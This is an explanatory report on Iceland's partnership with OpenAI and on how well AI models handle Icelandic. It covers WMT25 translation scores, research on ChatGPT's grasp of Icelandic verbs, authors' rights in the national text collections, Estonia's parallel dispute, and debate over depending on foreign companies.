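The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, holds a yearly contest in which people judge whole passages. The organisers of the 2025 contest chose difficult texts where they could, from news, fiction, speech and social media. Professional translators marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report these results for English into Icelandic:

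| Translator | Score |
|---|---|
| Human professional | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 77.6 |
| Erlendur (Miðeind) | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 68.0 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 47.8 |

The human translator was clearly the best in Icelandic, unlike in most of the other languages. Gemini did at least as well as the human in 10 of the 16 language pairs, so Icelandic was still behind in 2025. The difference between Erlendur and GPT-4.1 is too small to be meaningful.

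Miðeind, the company that trained GPT-4 in Icelandic, runs its own translation service, Erlendur, on models from OpenAI's competitors. Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* that they used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the first contest results came out, Miðeind replaced Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Erlendur looks up difficult words in a dictionary before translating, then runs the result through Miðeind's grammar checker, because language models still produce ungrammatical sentences and made-up words in Icelandic.

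### How much the partnership explains

No published test compares the same model with and without the volunteers' data. Each new GPT model differed from the last in many ways, so a higher score can't be credited to any one change. A model can also apply skills learned in other languages to Icelandic. *Icelandic Math Eval*, a 2026 study, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 81% and 93% of its mathematics problems in Icelandic. The study attributes this to reasoning ability that transfers between languages.

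The translation contest shows no sign that the partnership gave OpenAI a lasting advantage in Icelandic. With such an advantage, GPT-4.1 should do better against its rivals in Icelandic than in Estonian, another small language with complicated word endings, which had no part in the 2023 project. GPT-4.1 finished 9.6 points behind Gemini in Icelandic and 6.6 behind in Estonian. It beat Claude 4 by about 20 points in Icelandic and 19 in Estonian. The comparison is rough, because it uses only one pair of languages, and Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores between languages.

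This comparison is less informative about the value of Iceland's data. The data is openly licensed, so Google and Anthropic may have trained on many of the same documents. If they did, the data could have improved every company's models without making OpenAI's stand out.

Icelandic might not have improved as much without deliberate work, because a new model can be better in English and no better in a small language. Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the agency that serves Ireland's Irish-speaking areas, reports something similar for Irish in *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*. GPT-5 has slipped down the agency's ranking, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash outperforms the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

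Because GPT-4 Turbo's results were mixed, the effect of the text collection is uncertain. OpenAI could measure it by training the same model with and without the Icelandic data and giving both versions Miðeind's test.

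## Praise and criticism in Iceland

Icelandic officials praised the partnership when OpenAI launched GPT-4, and it seems to have met little direct criticism in Iceland since. Icelanders have complained more about the quality of ChatGPT's Icelandic, the use of authors' texts, and AI's general effect on the language. Someone who thinks ChatGPT writes poor Icelandic may still be glad that Miðeind tried to improve it.

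### The officials' reasons

Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, the culture minister, called the cooperation "a fantastic milestone for our language" in the Icelandic government's launch-day announcement. She credited the Language Technology Programme, which her ministry oversaw, and said that working with OpenAI gave Icelandic "a distinct advantage" while most of the possibilities of AI were still unexplored. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir of Almannarómur called it "a major victory". Her organisation had set out four years earlier to get Icelandic into the tools that people use every day, and OpenAI, which made one of those tools, was now working directly with Iceland.

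President Guðni Th. Jóhannesson was more reserved, and his statement did not mention OpenAI or GPT-4. He said that new technology must improve people's lives and support the world's different languages, and that artificial intelligence could do this "if it is implemented with care". Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson of Miðeind, who had worked through the arrival of the personal computer and then the internet, called it a dream come true to join the next revolution at its start and support Icelandic along the way.

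All four had helped bring the work about, and they spoke before outsiders could test the result. Guðmundsdóttir's reason has held up best, because later GPT models became much better at Icelandic and people use them every day. Alfreðsdóttir's "advantage" is harder to see in the launch results, where GPT-4 scored higher in Latvian, Swahili and Welsh than in Icelandic.

The policy behind the partnership also had support from outside the government. The linguist Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson had spent years lobbying for Icelandic language technology, and in *Language Technology News*, a 2019 talk, he described an earlier success with Microsoft. When the President visited the company's headquarters with language technology specialists the year before, Microsoft announced that it had added Icelandic to its translation program. In another talk that year, Rögnvaldsson argued that young people may lose faith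 in Icelandic if they can't use it everywhere in Iceland, including with the digital assistants in their own homes. He gave both talks before the work with OpenAI began, so they support approaching technology companies in general and don't assess that project.

### A student newspaper tries ChatGPT

In April 2023, a writer for Stúdentablaðið, the University of Iceland's student newspaper, talked with ChatGPT in Icelandic and described the conversation in *Hi, my name is ChatGPT and I speak Icelandic*. The writer gave the chatbot an Icelandic woman's name, Málfríður, and soon noticed Danish words in its replies. The writer thought its Icelandic "could be better" and found the conversation almost laughable compared with what ChatGPT could do in English.

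The writer was still impressed that the chatbot had apparently learned rather good Icelandic so quickly and from so little material. The writer found the speed frightening, and thought that in a few years the chatbot might write Icelandic that nobody could tell from a person's.

This trial may not have tested the partnership's work. The article doesn't identify the model, and in April 2023 the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4, so the Danish words may have come from a model that Miðeind's volunteers never trained. The phrase "small amount of material" is also misleading, because although the volunteers wrote relatively little, the model had already learned from much more Icelandic on the internet.

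A writer in Stúdentablaðið was undecided about the partnership and wondered whether it was motivated by the wish to protect Icelandic or by "arrogance and a sense of inferiority". The published reactions contain little criticism more direct than this. The writer nevertheless came out in favour, describing the work as a significant step towards a permanent place for Icelandic in the digital world and naming the shortage of Icelandic material on the internet and on computers as the main threat to the language.

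### Does ChatGPT understand Icelandic verbs?

Mikael Lind of the University of Iceland asked whether ChatGPT understands the Icelandic it produces. In *Gervigreind og málhæfni* ("Artificial intelligence and linguistic competence"), a short article in the linguistics journal *Íslenskt mál og almenn málfræði*, Lind (2023) tested the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT on locative verbs, which describe putting something somewhere.

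Pouring and filling are the usual illustration in English. You can pour water into a glass, but you can't "pour a glass with water". You can fill a glass with water, but you can't "fill water into a glass". Icelandic makes a similar distinction:

- *hella vatni í glasið*, "pour water into the glass", where the object of the verb is the water
- *fylla glasið af vatni*, "fill the glass with water", where the object is the glass

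Linguists call verbs like *hella* (pour) content locatives and verbs like *fylla* (fill) container locatives. They differ in what the action causes. Pouring makes a liquid move in a certain way, even if the glass has a hole in it and stays empty. Filling brings a container into a certain state, whether you use a tap, dip the glass in a lake, or leave it out in the rain. The verb's object is the thing the verb describes most fully. Some verbs allow both patterns, with a difference in meaning. If you paint with red on a wall, you may leave only a small picture, but if you paint the wall red, you cover it.

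Lind concluded from his Icelandic examples that ChatGPT does not grasp these causal functions. He argues this is because it has no causal model of the real world, and therefore has neither agency in the philosophical sense nor a causal understanding of the language it was built on. He thinks people's causal model helps them understand and invent new sentences, and that they learn a language more effectively than ChatGPT, even though it has trained on more text than any human could read.

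The mistakes alone can't establish all of this. A beginner in Icelandic may use the wrong noun with *fylla* and still know what happens when a glass fills up. GPT-4's Icelandic was weak in 2023, and that could have caused its mistakes, rather than the lack of a model of the world. One way to check would be to ask the same questions in English. If ChatGPT answered them correctly, the problem would probably be its Icelandic.

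Correct answers would not be conclusive either, because a model can learn from ordinary text that *hella* goes with words for liquids. Invented verbs would make a better test. A researcher could tell the model that one new verb means to let a liquid drip slowly and another means to soak a container through, then ask it to use both in sentences. The model could not have seen the verbs in its training text, so it would have to work out the right object for each from its meaning.

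Newer models would probably do better on Lind's examples, since they inflect Icelandic much more accurately and solve most mathematics problems written in it, though he tested a different skill. His comparison with human learning is less likely to become outdated, because newer models have also needed far more text than a child hears. Better scores would not settle whether a system trained mainly on text can have a causal model at all, which is partly a philosophical question.

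Lind also thinks GPT-4 could become a tool in corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. Because such models find patterns in data from many languages, they might even help linguists study Universal Grammar, the theory that all human languages share an inborn structure.

His article followed a discussion of chatbots in the Icelandic press. He cites Þórhallur Eyþórsson's "Chomsky og spjallmennið" ("Chomsky and the chatbot"), which the newspaper *Morgunblaðið* published eleven days after GPT-4's launch, and Þórhallur Magnússon's "Að greina gervigreind" ("Analysing artificial intelligence"), which the news site *Vísir* published on 11 April.

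### Which Icelandic is correct?

Anyone who grades a model's Icelandic also has to decide what counts as a mistake, and Icelanders disagree about this. In a public talk, *Íslenska er alls konar* ("Icelandic comes in all kinds"), Rögnvaldsson (2025) argued that the standard taught in schools reflects careful writing from 80 to 100 years ago, and that at least 100 well-known "errors" are, in most cases, the normal speech of many people. One example, which he had discussed in 2019, is *mér langar* ("I want"), where the standard requires *mig langar*.

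Rögnvaldsson was not talking about AI, but a model trained on corrected answers learns whatever standard the correctors applied, and an older standard could make its Icelandic stiffer than most people's. This does not excuse GPT-4's mistakes at launch. Rögnvaldsson counts a new form as established only when a number of people use it and children who pick it up keep it as adults. *Fersk hrein vindur*, the model's ungrammatical version of "fresh clean wind", fails both that test and the traditional one.

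### Authors and their texts

Training a language model requires well-written text, and authors and publishers own much of the best Icelandic writing. According to Steingrímsson, the people who compiled Iceland's text collections consulted the rights holders but never paid them for the data. The compilers had not planned for models that write and can imitate an author's style and treatment of a subject. Steingrímsson added that the technology holds down the pay of professional writers and translators, and that the resulting texts and translations are not necessarily better. Confirming the effect on pay would require earnings data.

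Six months after the launch, artists and technologists discussed these problems at a meeting in Harpa, Reykjavík's concert hall. The programme, Háskólinn á Bifröst's *Málþing um gervigreind og höfundarétt* (2023), shows that Alfreðsdóttir opened the meeting. Þórhallur Magnússon, a professor of music at the University of Sussex, gave one of the talks. The closing panel included the novelist Sigríður Hagalín Björnsdóttir and Katla Ásgeirsdóttir, who ran business development at Miðeind.

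The Programme's compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland addresses two of the authors' fears. Shuffling 500-word fragments of each manuscript (about 160 for an 80,000-word novel) is meant to prevent copying, and omitting authors' names by default is meant to prevent imitation.

Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs writes that this "prevents" a model from recreating whole works or imitating named authors, which is probably too strong. Fragments of the same novel share characters and places, and the end of one may lead into the start of another, so someone with all the pieces could put many of them back in order. A model may also link an author to a style using reviews, interviews and extracts on the internet. The measures make both kinds of misuse harder, and authors can decide whether to contribute a manuscript. But the measures cover only texts that pass through the Programme.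 They can't stop a company from training on a book it got elsewhere, and they don't address pay for authors.

Estonia had a more public quarrel over a similar question. In Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism*, Natalie Jenkins writes that the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs announced that Meta would be the second developer of language models to get access to the national collection of Estonian texts. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, and the culture minister, Heidy Purga, objected that the country's media archives "should not be given away lightly and for free". The justice ministry then changed its press release to say that Meta was the second company to be interested.

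Other Estonian officials defended the plan. Education minister Kristina Kallas said that giving the collection to the major models was right if Estonians didn't want their language to disappear from technology. Arvi Tavast, who heads the institute that manages the collection, said that Meta would have no exclusive rights and that the state had been trying unsuccessfully since 2020 to persuade large developers to use the data.

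Iceland avoided a quarrel over any one company because it had already decided to publish the Programme's data for everyone. It made that decision before ChatGPT, when few people could have known how valuable such text would become. Tavast's experience suggests that Iceland could not have charged much anyway, since a company that hesitates to take a small language's data for free is unlikely to pay for it. If the public benefits from good Icelandic in AI models, the state could pay the authors itself and still give the text away.

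### Relying on a foreign company

OpenAI decides what its models cost, who may use them and how much effort to spend on Icelandic. *Gervigreind á Íslandi* ("Artificial intelligence in Iceland"), an undated policy paper, lists this kind of dependence among its dangers because foreign suppliers can change their prices or terms, and the laws of their home countries can change without notice. It adds that Iceland must either process sensitive health and government data abroad or leave it unused. It proposes running AI models securely under Icelandic jurisdiction instead.

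Jenkins makes this objection more broadly in Eesti Elu. She argues that a language's survival should not depend on foreign corporate interests, and that models built mainly on American English can spread American norms even when they answer in another language. The Estonian entrepreneur Indrek Seppo, whom she quotes, worries that children may speak Estonian with AI "but with an American mindset". The Icelandic ministry also fears that AI could lead to a single global culture, but its answer is to give the companies more local text and knowledge.

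Iceland's open licences partly address the objection about dependence. Any developer can train on the Programme's data, and Miðeind's own translation service already runs on models from OpenAI's competitors. If OpenAI raised its prices or lost interest in Icelandic, users could switch to another provider, though probably another American company. The data licences also give Iceland no rights over the models that companies train on the data.

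A European project called TrustLLM goes further. Miðeind says that it and the University of Iceland joined nine other partners to build a large language model for the Germanic languages, which include Icelandic, with particular attention to the smaller ones. The partners include research institutes in Sweden, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, and a German supercomputing centre. They planned to look for ways to make a model proficient in a language with little text, make its answers more reliable, and use less energy. The project has seven million euros, about a fifth of it for the two Icelandic partners, and was due to run for three years from November 2023.

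That is a small budget for building a large language model, so TrustLLM is unlikely to displace GPT or its main rivals. But it could address part of the objection without matching them. A hospital that can't send patient records abroad might accept a weaker model that it could run in Iceland, if the model's Icelandic was good enough.

The government has continued to approach foreign companies despite concerns about depending on them. *Íslenskan okkar, alls staðar* ("Our Icelandic, everywhere"), the steering group's plan for the years after 2023 (Ólafsson, Jónsdóttir and Guðmundsson, 2024), has a section on continuing the international push and another on a centre for language technology and AI in Iceland.

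### Whether better AI will keep Icelandic alive

Miðeind still regards AI as a danger to Icelandic. Linda Heimisdóttir, a linguist, took over from Þorsteinsson as its chief executive in 2023. In her TEDx talk in Reykjavík, *Will AI be able to speak your language?*, she names English-centred tools such as ChatGPT as a risk to smaller languages and proposes ways to bring those languages into large models. In September 2025 she called on national radio for more awareness of the importance of using Icelandic in digital life. The company titled its summary of the interview *Action needed to preserve our mother tongue in artificial intelligence*. In January 2026, the BBC World Service interviewed Miðeind about whether English would become the "mother tongue" of AI.

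Miðeind sells Icelandic language software, so it has a commercial interest in this message. Still, after three years of work with OpenAI, it did not say the problem was solved.

The ministry is more hopeful about what good models could do. It expects them to subtitle children's videos and games, and eventually to dub them into Icelandic in real time, so that children hear more of the language while they are learning it. Models could also simplify texts and describe images for people with disabilities. The ministry bases its argument about businesses on the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all of them end up worse off. A company can save money by working only in English, but if every company does so, Icelandic loses much of its place in working life, which few of them may have wanted. Cheap and accurate translation would reduce the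 saving, and so the temptation to work only in English.

Rögnvaldsson thinks Icelandic could collapse within a few decades, as Irish did in the second half of the 19th century. Children now encounter English at a much younger age than they used to, and they use it interactively. His remedies are mostly things that people have to do for each other: read to children and talk to them more, make far more Icelandic entertainment for the young, stop constantly correcting people, and teach Icelandic to immigrants on a much larger scale. He also wants Icelanders to translate as much as possible, which AI could clearly help with.

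The ministry says AI can make Icelandic services easier to use for second-language speakers, who are 18% of the population. Rögnvaldsson lists technology that erases the borders between languages among the pressures on Icelandic, and observes that people already seem to manage in Iceland without knowing the language. Being able to read letters from the tax office through ChatGPT helps newcomers, but it also gives them less reason to learn Icelandic.
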